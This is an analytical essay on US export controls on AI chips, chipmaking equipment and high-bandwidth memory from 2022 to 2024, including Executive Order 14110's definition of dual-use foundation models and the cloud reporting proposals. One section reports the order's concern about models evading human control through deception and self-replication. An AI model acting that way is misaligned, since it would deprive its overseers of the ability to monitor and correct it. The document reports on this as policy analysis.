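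The commenter who wrote that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older chips (Topic 15) also addressed AI. If China did need more advanced chips for AI-driven systems, the commenter wrote, it could probably develop and make them, though more slowly and at significant cost. BIS's reply discusses hypersonic missiles and supercomputers but does not answer this point or mention AI, which is central to the case BIS makes a few pages later.

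BIS answered only the easier half of the objection. It could have answered the other half by pointing out that the chip inside a weapon is usually different from the chips that trained the weapon's software. An army can train a model in a data centre full of advanced processors and then run a smaller version on an older chip aboard a drone. A survey of the chips inside Chinese weapons is therefore weak evidence of whether the armed forces depend on advanced ones. BIS's later argument about training implies this, but BIS never made the connection. As for domestic production, making it slower and more expensive is roughly what one can hope for from an export control, and BIS had used similar reasoning to defend the speed of the 2022 rule.

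The commenter who wrote of the frontier of AI predicted that AI would probably matter so much to security and prosperity that China would feel strong pressure to keep up and might explore every viable path (Topic 12). The commenter expected this pressure to grow as chips made elsewhere pulled ahead of those available to developers in China, including its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army. If the commenter is right, the controls strengthen China's motive to get around them by widening the gap in chips.

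BIS acknowledged the comment but mostly discussed other matters. After a remark on AI and military-civil fusion, it turned to a second commenter, who had welcomed the 2022 rule as a protection against human rights abuses. It cited its October 2019 Entity List decision on Xinjiang, which had also covered the regional police bureau and eighteen local bureaus. That decision is evidence about surveillance, but it predates ChatGPT by three years and cannot show that surveillance depends on frontier models.

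BIS did not say whether it expected China to keep up, but it responded to the prediction by closing some of the paths. The chip rule set new limits on subsidiaries and third countries, and the equipment rule set new limits on machines. Elsewhere, BIS accepted that the restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opening (Topic 18), and explained that it had aimed at "key gateway items" that China needs but does not make.

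Two other commenters raised trade (Topic 9). One wrote that American companies often reinvest their earnings from China in research, which helps them stay ahead of Chinese and other competitors. The other, who had accused the United States of contradicting its own advocacy of free trade, also warned that China might retaliate. BIS has the better case when it denies protectionism. A protectionist measure shields domestic companies from foreign competitors, whereas these rules cost American companies sales and, as BIS pointed out in the equipment rule, do not restrict imports from China. But the rules could still be meant to hold back an economic rival, since a government might accept lost sales for that purpose too.

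BIS also claimed that its focused controls restricted trade for security reasons "while not impairing trade for civil applications". This is hard to believe. A Chinese company that wants an H800 for purely civilian work needs a licence, and BIS's default is to refuse it. BIS had just invoked military-civil fusion in the same answer, and a control based on that premise is bound to stop some civilian sales. In the equipment rule, BIS claimed more carefully that the 2022 controls had interfered with commercial trade "no more than necessary".

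BIS said it took concerns about retaliation into account but could not let them deter it. It did not respond to the point about research. That is the more serious gap, because Congress had told BIS to ensure that controls do not damage American technological leadership, and controls could do so by reducing research spending.

BIS also summarized its 2022 reasons in this answer. It listed several military uses, "among other things", and did not mention surveillance or AI. This is further, though weak, evidence that BIS thought of the military reasons first, since the question was about trade.

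### The equipment rule of the same day

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended the controls to more of the machines that make advanced chips. It added equipment for etching silicon, depositing very thin films and growing crystalline layers, along with some lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. BIS had determined that, with limited exceptions, manufacturers use the added machines only for advanced-node logic chips. The licence requirement now covered every country under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, as well as China and Macau.

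BIS repeated its 2022 reasons more closely in the equipment rule than in the chip rule. It wrote that it had imposed the original controls to restrict China's military modernization and degrade its ability to violate human rights. It again named radar and jamming among the uses of AI. The argument also starts one step earlier, with the machines that make the advanced chips on which the AI capabilities depend.

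AI has a slightly different role in the national security section of this rule (88 FR 73437), where BIS listed "advanced AI systems" among "many concerning emerging technologies", beside autonomous weapons, cyberweapons, hypersonics and high-tech surveillance. In the chip rule, a model is dangerous because it helps someone build or use a weapon, but this list presents AI systems as if they were the same kind of danger as the weapons themselves. BIS did not develop the idea. It said China had stated that it would use these technologies in its next generation of military capabilities and for activities "contrary to democratic values", though the quoted phrase is almost certainly BIS's own wording.

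In the equipment rule, BIS said that China aimed to field a military by 2027 that could deter the United States from intervening in a crisis over Taiwan. The chip rule had not given a date or place for the military threat, though the 2027 date would have been a more persuasive reason for restricting chips than equipment. A chip plant takes years to build and equip, and weapons take years to develop, so a machine withheld in late 2023 would probably affect few of the weapons that China fields by 2027. An army could use newly trained AI models much sooner.

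BIS also said much more about Chinese self-sufficiency than it had in 2022, when it objected in one sentence to China's making such chips "indigenously". It now described China's latest Five-Year Plan as an attempt to design and produce advanced-node chips without foreign help. BIS argued that the United States, as a leader in chipmaking equipment, therefore had to regulate "the next increment of semiconductor development". This partly fills the gap in BIS's answers on Chinese ambition and domestic production, because the United States can withhold the equipment if China responds to the chip controls by making its own chips.

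BIS linked a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry to China's armed forces through military-civil fusion, though such an industry is not in itself a military threat and many countries want one. Responding to complaints that the 2022 rule was too broad (Topic 1), BIS added that the Chinese government can demand information and assistance from companies. On this view, a company's own intentions matter little. BIS still called its method a "scalpel approach".

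### Biren and Moore Threads

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 13 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. They are two companies, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries, according to *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2023), a note by the American law firm Thompson Hine. Under BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023), the bureau presumes it will refuse a licence to supply them with any goods under US jurisdiction. A foreign direct product rule also applies, so the licence requirement can apply to a foreign factory that manufactures their chips.

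BIS referred readers to the forthcoming chip rule for the reasoning. It wrote that advanced chips can provide AI capabilities for developing weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. This is the list from the introduction to the chip rule, with surveillance and without frontier models. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented all three rules together at a public briefing on 6 November 2023, but their explanations of AI do not match:

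| Where BIS gave its reasons | How it described AI | Surveillance or human rights mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, introduction | "Advanced AI models" | Yes |
| Chip rule, national security section | Frontier models, dual-use foundation models | No |
| Equipment rule, introduction | "AI capabilities", "advanced AI" | Yes |
| Equipment rule, national security section | "Advanced AI systems" | Yes |
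| Entity List rule | "Artificial intelligence capabilities" | Yes |

If BIS had adopted frontier models as a new reason for the whole policy, the term would probably appear in more than one of these places. The Entity List rule doesn't use it, even though that rule also concerns AI chips. This weakens the other possible explanation, that the term may have seemed relevant only to the chip rule because developers use chips to train models.

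The Entity List rule also shows how little BIS now needed to know about a company before listing it. A committee of officials from several departments decides on additions by majority vote. It must have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The organisations that BIS listed in 2015 and 2019 had, in its view, supported work on nuclear explosives or taken part in repression in Xinjiang. Against Biren and Moore Threads, BIS cited only that they develop advanced chips. The rest of its explanation concerns what someone could do with such chips, and it mentioned no sale to the Chinese armed forces or police. By that standard, any Chinese company that designed a competitive AI chip could expect to be listed.

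## Cloud training and the legal definition of a dual-use foundation model, 2023 to 2024

The October 2023 chip rule let Chinese companies keep renting computing time from foreign cloud providers. It also used the term "dual-use foundation model" without defining it. Near the end of the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised the cloud problem in a list of questions to the public, which used the term again (88 FR 73486). Thirteen days after BIS released the rule, President Biden signed an executive order that defined such models by the dangers they could pose, regardless of who used them. BIS proposed two rules based on this definition but had finalized neither when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

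### Renting chips instead of buying them

A customer of "infrastructure as a service" rents processors, storage and networks in a provider's data centre and runs its own software on them. Because the customer never receives a chip, BIS regards the rental as a service outside its export regulations, as CSET (2024) explained. BIS could still restrict what Americans do to support a foreign customer, but those controls covered work on weapons of mass destruction and chipmaking, not the training of AI models. They also could not apply to a foreign provider that kept Americans out of the sale.

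BIS asked what further rules it might need for customers who rent computing power to develop "large dual-use AI foundation models with potential capabilities of concern". It suggested that cloud providers might recognise such models by the number of parameters (weights) or the amount of computing or data used in training. It also asked providers how they would know that a customer was developing such a model, and what they could do about it without changing their business much.

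BIS did not mention China in this question. CSET inferred that BIS had two aims. The first, keeping Chinese companies away from restricted chips, was narrow and matched the existing controls. The second, monitoring large models built by anyone, was much broader, and CSET wrote that it "extends far beyond" the objectives of the export controls. CSET's reading is more natural than the other possibility, that BIS took China for granted because the rest of the rule is about little else. In another question on the same page, BIS asked about companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, so it did specify places when they mattered.

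CSET advised against restricting Chinese cloud customers. It thought the greatest risk came from Chinese cloud companies with data centres abroad, which BIS had already dealt with through its headquarters rule. China's data law also limited what companies could send to foreign servers. With restrictions, the United States would lose sight of what Chinese developers were doing, and customers would move to providers elsewhere. The Indian company Yotta, for example, had ordered 16,000 H100s for delivery by July 2024, and nobody needed a licence to ship them to India. CSET expected Chinese demand for foreign computing to grow if the gap in chips widened, so its advice was mainly for the short term.

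CSET also thought that Chinese organisations were unlikely to put military work on American servers, for fear of espionage. If so, restricting cloud customers would mostly stop civilian companies, which would weaken the military reason BIS gave for its controls. BIS could reply that a civilian company might train a model abroad and then pass it to the armed forces. That is plausible, since a finished model is a set of files and easy to copy, but it again depends on the argument about military-civil fusion.

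CSET considered a training-compute threshold imperfect but probably the best option for the broader aim of monitoring. Developers could divide the work among several providers so that none of them saw a training run above the threshold. A model might also acquire a dangerous ability only late in its development, and its developers might discover it only in testing. CSET knew of no standard definition of "capabilities of concern" and suggested that BIS could avoid the problem by treating all large models alike and paying attention to who was training them, with more concern for a Chinese company than a British one.

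### Chips that work only in small groups

BIS also asked for hardware that would let it exempt some powerful chips from the licence requirement. The chips would have to work normally in small groups but be of little use in the large clusters on which developers train foundation models. In its example, a manufacturer sells a set of up to 256 AI chips with ordinary processors and network cards. The chips communicate quickly within the set, but in at least one direction, the set can exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside it.

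The limit of 1 gigabyte per second is very low, one six-hundredth of the 2022 threshold for a single chip's links. Suppose a developer joins several sets of chips to train a model with 100 billion parameters, and each set must regularly send the others an update for every parameter. At two bytes per parameter, each update is 200 gigabytes and takes 200 seconds to send. If training requires 100,000 such exchanges, the chips will be idle for more than seven months in total.

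A developer could avoid the wait by using only one set, but would then have too little computing power. The fastest H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 256 of them perform about 2.5 × 10^17. Running without a pause, they would need twelve and a half years to carry out 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden chose later that month for reporting large models.

BIS suggested enforcing the limit with cryptography. Each device would prove that it belonged to the set by sending the others a digital signature, made with a secret key in a tamperproof part of the chip. A buyer could not add more chips to the set because they would lack valid keys. BIS asked for designs that were difficult to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost, time to market and likely demand. A working paper on such mechanisms from RAND, an American policy institute, uses the wording of BIS's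 question as its subtitle. The paper is listed in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

The limit would work only as long as training requires frequent, heavy communication, and CSET pointed out that developers can already spread training across chips in different data centres. If they learn to exchange updates rarely, or to compress them, a slow connection will hinder them much less. The limit would also do little to stop a buyer from running a finished model, since a set of 256 chips can hold a large model and the text it produces takes up very little space.

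The exemption would have been hard to reconcile with the military uses that BIS had listed a few pages earlier. In *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), experts at the Washington think tank CNAS wrote that developers need thousands to tens of thousands of restricted chips to train a leading foundation model at reasonable cost, but only tens to hundreds for the best specialised models in areas such as image classification and robotic navigation. They expected specialised models to become more relevant to the uses BIS wanted to prevent.

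A set of 256 chips would be enough to train models for many of the uses on BIS's list. Under this design, a Chinese laboratory could have bought such a set without a licence and trained a model to recognise targets or steer a drone, both of which are on the list. BIS accepted that the design would leave AI training possible "at a small or medium scale". This is perhaps the best evidence in the chip rule that BIS had begun to worry more about very large models than about military AI in general. However, BIS was only asking for ideas, and the chips stayed under control.

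### The definition in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Under section 3(k) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a dual-use foundation model is an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

- Its developers trained it on broad data, as opposed to examples of a single task.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from the data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word of a text.
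- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

Many ordinary language models meet the first four conditions, so the fifth does most of the work. The order contains three examples of how a model could pose such a risk:

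1. It could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. It could enable powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets.
3. It could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Under Biden's definition, a model still counts if its developer has built in safeguards to stop users from exploiting these abilities. A chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses is therefore a dual-use foundation model if it meets the other conditions. This makes sense if safeguards are easy to remove, and it fits the definition's reference to easy modification.

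Only the second danger closely matches one that BIS had described in the chip rule. BIS had also written about weapons of mass destruction, but its concern was that China would use AI to design them. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and employs many experts. A model that helps non-experts is dangerous mainly because terrorists, criminals or other small groups could use it to make weapons they could not otherwise make.

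The third danger has no counterpart in the preamble of the chip rule. Its wording is slightly ambiguous, since a person might also use a model to deceive a regulator. But Biden also required developers to report any tests of "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", which suggests that he meant a model that copies itself or hides what it is doing. On that reading, the danger comes from the model and could arise in an American laboratory whose staff intend no harm.

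BIS had objected to frontier models because the Chinese armed forces might use them. The order's definition added a concern about what a model could do, regardless of the user's nationality or purpose. Such a model was a matter of national security even if an American company had trained it for American customers. The definition also used "dual-use" more broadly than export control does, since none of the three examples has to involve armed forces.

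Biden's definition applied only to the order, not to the chip rule, and BIS may have meant something different when it used the term two weeks earlier. Even so, two parts of the same administration are unlikely to have arrived at so unusual a term independently in the same month. BIS had asked about "capabilities of concern" without listing any, and my guess is that officials may already have been discussing a list like Biden's. However, the military uses that BIS did list are quite different from the capabilities on Biden's list.

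The order based developers' reporting requirements on computation, which is easier to measure than danger. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences, such as DNA. They also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with connections above 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 of the fastest H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic would have that capacity. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

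### The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers

Biden gave Commerce 90 days to propose rules for American cloud providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January. BIS gave malicious cyber activity as its reason. Foreign hackers had rented American servers to steal data, spy and threaten critical infrastructure, and could quickly move to new servers after an attack. BIS now feared that they would also rent enough computing power to train large AI models that could assist or automate their hacking.

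Much of the proposal had little to do with AI. On 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump had ordered rules on identity checks for foreign cloud customers, and BIS was only now proposing them. Providers would have to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of a customer company or exercised substantial control over it. Some commenters on an earlier notice doubted that this would work, because hackers know how to avoid identity checks.

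The part on AI would have required a provider to report to Commerce when it knew that a foreign customer might train a large AI model that could help hackers. BIS defined this category as models that met the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model, or other technical conditions "of concern", and that could aid or automate cyber operations. Its examples ranged from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation. BIS did not include the dangers of non-experts making weapons or models evading human control.

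The reporting duty applied to customers from every foreign country, although Raimondo named China when she spoke publicly about the proposal. BIS had thus chosen the broader of the two aims that CSET identified. But the proposal would have done less about China than the question in the chip rule implied. A Chinese company could still have trained its model after the provider filed a report, unless Commerce also restricted its account. BIS also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies from its definition of an American provider, so customers could have avoided being reported by using those subsidiaries.

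### The September 2024 proposal on model developers

BIS published proposed reporting rules for American developers on 11 September 2024 (89 FR 73612). Every quarter, developers would have to tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, and any cluster above the capacity limit, under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send them questions about security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of safety tests, which they would have 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, which were above "all or virtually all models in use". It had already sent developers a mandatory survey in January.

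The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copied Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model into the proposed rule, including all three dangers and the sentence on safeguards. In the title of its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS called the developers of these models "frontier AI developers". It had also treated the two terms as equivalent in October 2023.

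The main reason BIS gave was that American defence companies would need these models. It wanted to know whether enough models would be available, whether they were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. If too few companies were developing suitable models, the government might have to "stimulate development" in the United States of the same kind of model that BIS was trying to hold back in China.

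In making this case, BIS supplied some of the evidence missing from the chip rule. It wrote that manufacturers already used AI to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more accurate and manoeuvrable, and to help radar and satellites separate signals from noise. Its sources were mostly announcements and product pages from companies such as Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. They support the claim that AI improves weapons, but BIS cited them as evidence about AI models in general. It wrote only that foundation models "could" improve such products further.

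BIS ended its argument with the dangers in Biden's definition. It wrote that the defence industry had to prepare for foreign adversaries or "non-state actors" who might use the models to develop weapons. It asked for tests of whether a model could help such people make biological weapons or find software vulnerabilities, and whether it could copy itself. BIS reused some of the definition's wording in its December 2024 rule.

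BIS probably stressed the defence industry because it was using the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to collect information about whether American industry can support national defence. BIS therefore had to present even a self-copying model as a matter for defence suppliers. The cloud proposal was similarly constrained because it relied on emergency powers that presidents had invoked against malicious cyber activity. That the two proposals gave different reasons is therefore weak evidence that officials had changed their minds about which danger mattered most.

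Both rules were still proposals when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Later that month he ordered officials to review every action agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). Trump's 2021 order provided a separate legal basis for the identity checks on cloud customers, but not for the reports on foreign training runs. The chip controls stayed in force because BIS had issued them under the Export Control Reform Act and had never made a licence depend on Biden's definition.

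## The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment

After October 2023 a Chinese company could not buy an H800 without a licence, but it could still design its own AI chip and import the memory for it. Huawei did this with its Ascend 910B processor, which used memory from the South Korean company Samsung, according to *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and restricted more of the machines that China would need to make the memory and the processors itself. BIS set out these controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and gave exporters until 31 December to comply with most of them.

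### How high-bandwidth memory works

A processor holds a small amount of data on its own chip and fetches the rest, including the weights of a large model, from separate DRAM chips. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that ordinary DRAM stores a lot of data cheaply but has low bandwidth, which is the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast because it has a very large number of connections. Manufacturers stack thin DRAM dies, join them with vertical wires called through-silicon vias, and place the stack right beside the processor. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a stack made by the American company Micron, with twelve dies of 24 gigabits each on top of a base die containing logic circuits. Together, the twelve dies hold 36 gigabytes.

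An earlier Micron product shows how a wide connection makes memory fast. AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* describes a memory system 4,096 bits wide, which means four stacks with 1,024 data connections each. If each connection carries 9.2 billion bits per second, one stack delivers 1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8, or about 1,200 gigabytes per second, and four deliver about 4,800.

Suppose a processor with these four stacks runs a model with 70 billion weights and stores each weight in one byte. The model takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits in four stacks of 24 gigabytes. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and for every token the processor has to read all the weights. The memory therefore sets a maximum speed for a single conversation:

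- 4,800 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes per token = about 69 tokens per second

The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 140 billion operations. The fastest H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for about 14,000 tokens. With this memory, a processor of that speed would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. With memory a tenth as fast, it would produce about 7 tokens per second, and so would a more powerful processor.

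Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once, since the processor can read a weight once and use it in every conversation. In this example, about 200 simultaneous conversations would keep the processor busy. But each conversation also needs its own memory, which grows with the conversation's length, so a company may run short of memory before reaching that number. Developers also process many texts together during training, which reduces the wait for weights, but the processor still has to store and fetch many intermediate results.

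HBM also accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to an estimate cited in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

### The limit on memory sold separately

BIS added HBM to the Control List as entry 3A090.c, next to the two tiers of AI chips. It defined a new measure:

- Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

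A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence for China if its bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS wrote that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded this limit, while ordinary consumer memory had far lower bandwidth. It used density for much the same reason as in its 2023 chip rule. If it had limited only the bandwidth of each stack, a chip designer could have used more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

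HBM2E, the generation used in Huawei's Ascend 910B, reached 461 gigabytes per second per stack. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* put the area of a stack at between 100 and 125 square millimetres. That gives a bandwidth density of between 3.7 (461 ÷ 125) and 4.6 (461 ÷ 100) gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so HBM2E needs a licence. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of refusal if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, and a presumption of approval for most foreign companies operating there.

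The licence requirement begins at a density of 2, so it covers the older HBM2, which The Next Platform estimates has a density of about 3.1. An exporter may be able to ship HBM2 under a new licence exception for memory with a density below 3.3. CSIS gave 3.3, rather than 2, as the threshold for the country-wide control, and that is roughly where a ban begins in practice.

The exception has strict conditions, because BIS feared that buyers would divert the memory into AI chips:

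- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of friendly countries.
- The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly, without a distributor.
- The exporter must ship the memory straight to the site that will package it with the processor.
- The finished chip must stay below the limits on computing power and performance density, apart from some work for foreign companies under a temporary licence.

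If the packaging site does not belong to an American or allied company, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the memory units inside them. If there is a discrepancy of more than 1 per cent, the exporter must investigate before sending anything more. The exporter must report an unexplained discrepancy to BIS within 60 days.

The density measure has a weakness similar to the one Nvidia exploited with the H20's large die. If a stack is packaged, BIS counts the area of the whole package, so a bigger package lowers the density. An HBM2E stack would escape the control in a package of about 231 square millimetres (461 ÷ 2). But that package would take up about twice the usual space beside the processor, making it a poor solution for a designer who needs several stacks.

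The new entry does not cover HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, provided that the main function of the combined product is processing. BIS applies only the older limits on the processor to such products. An HBM stack already has a logic die at its base, so a seller might have claimed that every stack was a combined product. BIS therefore specified that a stack remains controlled if the logic attached to it serves only as an interface.

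CSIS quoted that last provision to explain why Nvidia could keep selling the H20 in China, but the provision extends the control and exempts nothing. The H20 remained exportable because it is a processor, and BIS had not changed the limits for processors.

Micron and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate the world market for HBM. A control on American exports alone would have affected only Micron. But the Korean companies use American machines to make their chips, and BIS already had a foreign direct product rule for advanced computing that covered goods made this way.

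### A new definition of advanced DRAM

The 2022 restrictions on supplying Chinese plants that make advanced-node chips also cover memory, so the definition of advanced DRAM determines which memory plants can buy American equipment and parts.

For DRAM, BIS had used a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a chip's repeating pattern, so it measures how finely a manufacturer can print across the surface. It does not measure how compactly the manufacturer arranges the memory cells or how many layers it stacks.

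Suppose a plant makes memory dies with a half-pitch of 19 nanometres, and each die stores 16 gigabits on 100 square millimetres, a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre. A stack of eight dies stores 128 gigabits in the same area, which raises the density to 1.28 gigabits per square millimetre. The half-pitch is still 19 nanometres, so the plant would have remained outside the old definition even if all its dies went into HBM.

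BIS replaced half-pitch with two tests, either of which is sufficient: a memory cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The first applies to smaller or more compact cells, and the second also applies to stacks, because BIS divides the capacity of the whole stack by the area it covers. The stack in the example exceeds the density limit more than four times over. (In describing the measure, BIS wrote "gigabytes" where the limit is in gigabits, an eightfold difference. It is presumably a slip.)

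The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it meant to prevent workarounds without changing the current effect of its controls on plants. Six weeks later, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) corrected the rule's DRAM cell-size and density figures. BIS had taken them from an industry roadmap's theoretical model of 18-nanometre DRAM, but the DRAM that factories actually made at that level had larger cells and a lower density.

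| Date of rule | Tests for advanced DRAM (any one is enough) |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| December 2024 | Cell area below 0.0019 µm²; density above 0.288 Gb/mm² |
| January 2025 | Cell area below 0.0026 µm²; density above 0.20 Gb/mm²; more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

*Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a set of briefing slides from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), appears to show that the mistake would have let a plant just outside the December limits make dies good enough for HBM3, which BIS would not let foreign companies sell to China. A plant just outside the January limits could make dies for HBM2 at best. The new test for vias also helps when one company makes the dies and another stacks them, because an inspector can count the vias on a single die before stacking.

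### The machines and the software

Making HBM requires DRAM dies, a base die and a way to package them together, according to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*. BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls, including several used to make HBM. One is an etching machine that makes the holes for through-silicon vias. BIS controls it if it can etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres per minute and with very little variation. BIS believed that manufacturers of older chips do not need holes this deep and narrow.

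BIS sorted the equipment into two classes. Machines that are useful only for advanced chips need a licence for export to anywhere in China. BIS lists machines that also have legitimate uses in making older chips separately, and restricts them mainly when they are going to particular plants. The rule loosened the October 2023 controls by moving seven kinds of machine, including some for annealing, cleaning and less advanced lithography, from the stricter class to the more lenient one.

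Many of the additions in the lenient class concern multipatterning, in which a manufacturer prints a pattern in several passes to get finer details than its lithography machine can print in one. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. CSIS wrote that China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, relied on multipatterning to make 7-nanometre chips, including AI chips for Huawei. Each pass must line up almost exactly with the one before, so BIS restricted instruments that measure the alignment. BIS also restricted software that splits a pattern into passes or corrects it for distortions in printing.

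The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new controls on three types of software in its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). It also clarified that a digital key needs the same licence as the program it unlocks. A company on the Entity List that already has American design software may therefore be unable to renew it.

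Exporters had found it hard to tell which plants made advanced chips. CSIS reported a claim by SemiAnalysis that SMIC bought machines for 28-nanometre production and used them for 7-nanometre chips. Chinese customs data are consistent with this kind of buying. Rhodium Group found that the average price of lithography systems imported into China rose by more than 200 per cent between early 2022 and early 2024, while the worldwide average price of comparable systems from the Dutch manufacturer ASML rose by about 20 per cent. Rhodium attributed most of the increase in China to purchases of more advanced machines.

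BIS responded by adding eight warning signs that exporters must investigate. One is an order for advanced equipment from a plant that supposedly makes only older chips. Another is a bridge or tunnel between such a plant and an advanced one, through which workers could move unfinished chips. BIS treats the two buildings as one plant unless it has confirmed in an advisory opinion that the production is not advanced.

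### One chip inside a foreign machine

China can also buy chipmaking machines from Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and American companies had expanded production in other countries. BIS therefore wrote two new foreign direct product rules. They go further than earlier rules of this kind, because a machine can fall under American law on account of a single component. Consider a machine for depositing thin films:

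1. A factory in Taiwan makes an ordinary control chip, and at least one of the machines it uses for this was built with American technology.
2. A South Korean company puts the chip into a deposition machine that it designed and built without American technology.
3. The company sells the machine to a plant in Shanghai.

Under the previous rules, a South Korean company could argue that its machine was not a product of American technology. The machine now counts as one if it contains a chip made with American tools. If it is also one of the advanced types on BIS's list, the company needs an American licence to ship it to China.

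A South Korean equipment maker may not know how a Taiwanese factory made the chips in its machines. BIS had concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in chip factories that companies can presume any chip was made with at least one. Any chip in a machine is therefore a warning sign that the rule applies, and every modern chipmaking machine needs chips. CSIS observed that BIS could conceivably use this to control every chipmaking machine in the world, including those that Chinese companies build with Chinese chips. CSIS thought that the United States did not expect to enforce the rule against Chinese companies in China, and that the rule would in practice affect American and allied manufacturers.

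The two rules differ in which machines and customers they cover:

| Rule | Machines | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment rule | Advanced types only | Anyone in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo |
| "Footnote 5" rule | A much longer list, including machines for older chips | 16 organisations on the Entity List |

The second rule is named after a footnote that marks these organisations on the Entity List. In January 2025 BIS extended the rule to any plant in the embargoed countries that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM, whether or not the plant is on the list.

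BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, among them Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. A Japanese company that built a deposition machine and shipped it from Japan would not need an American licence, but it would need one to ship the same machine from a factory in Malaysia. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not among the 33, but a country outside the group can gain an exemption for the advanced machines by adopting equivalent controls. Companies headquartered in China cannot use these exemptions by opening an office in Japan.

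BIS explained that it exempted the 33 countries because their governments belong to international export-control agreements and have the authority to control the equipment themselves. A government can meet this condition without actually controlling the equipment. Rhodium noted that Germany had so far resisted aligning its controls with the American ones, but thought the United States might revoke the exemption if this continued. The exemption leaves decisions about most of the important machines to the Japanese and Dutch governments, and the new rules mainly stop companies from getting around those governments by moving production elsewhere.

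### The 140 additions to the Entity List

On the same day, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports that nine of the new entries and seven older ones carry the Footnote 5 designation. All sixteen work closely with Huawei, according to Rhodium. They include subsidiaries of SMIC and several other chip plants.

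Most of the other additions were Chinese manufacturers of chipmaking equipment and their subsidiaries. These companies supply chip factories, unlike Biren and Moore Threads, which BIS listed in October 2023 because they design AI chips. Rhodium found that BIS had now listed nearly every prominent Chinese equipment maker, including Naura, whose sales had passed a billion dollars in two of the previous four quarters. BIS also listed Empyrean, which makes chip-design software, and investment firms that had helped Chinese companies acquire foreign technology.

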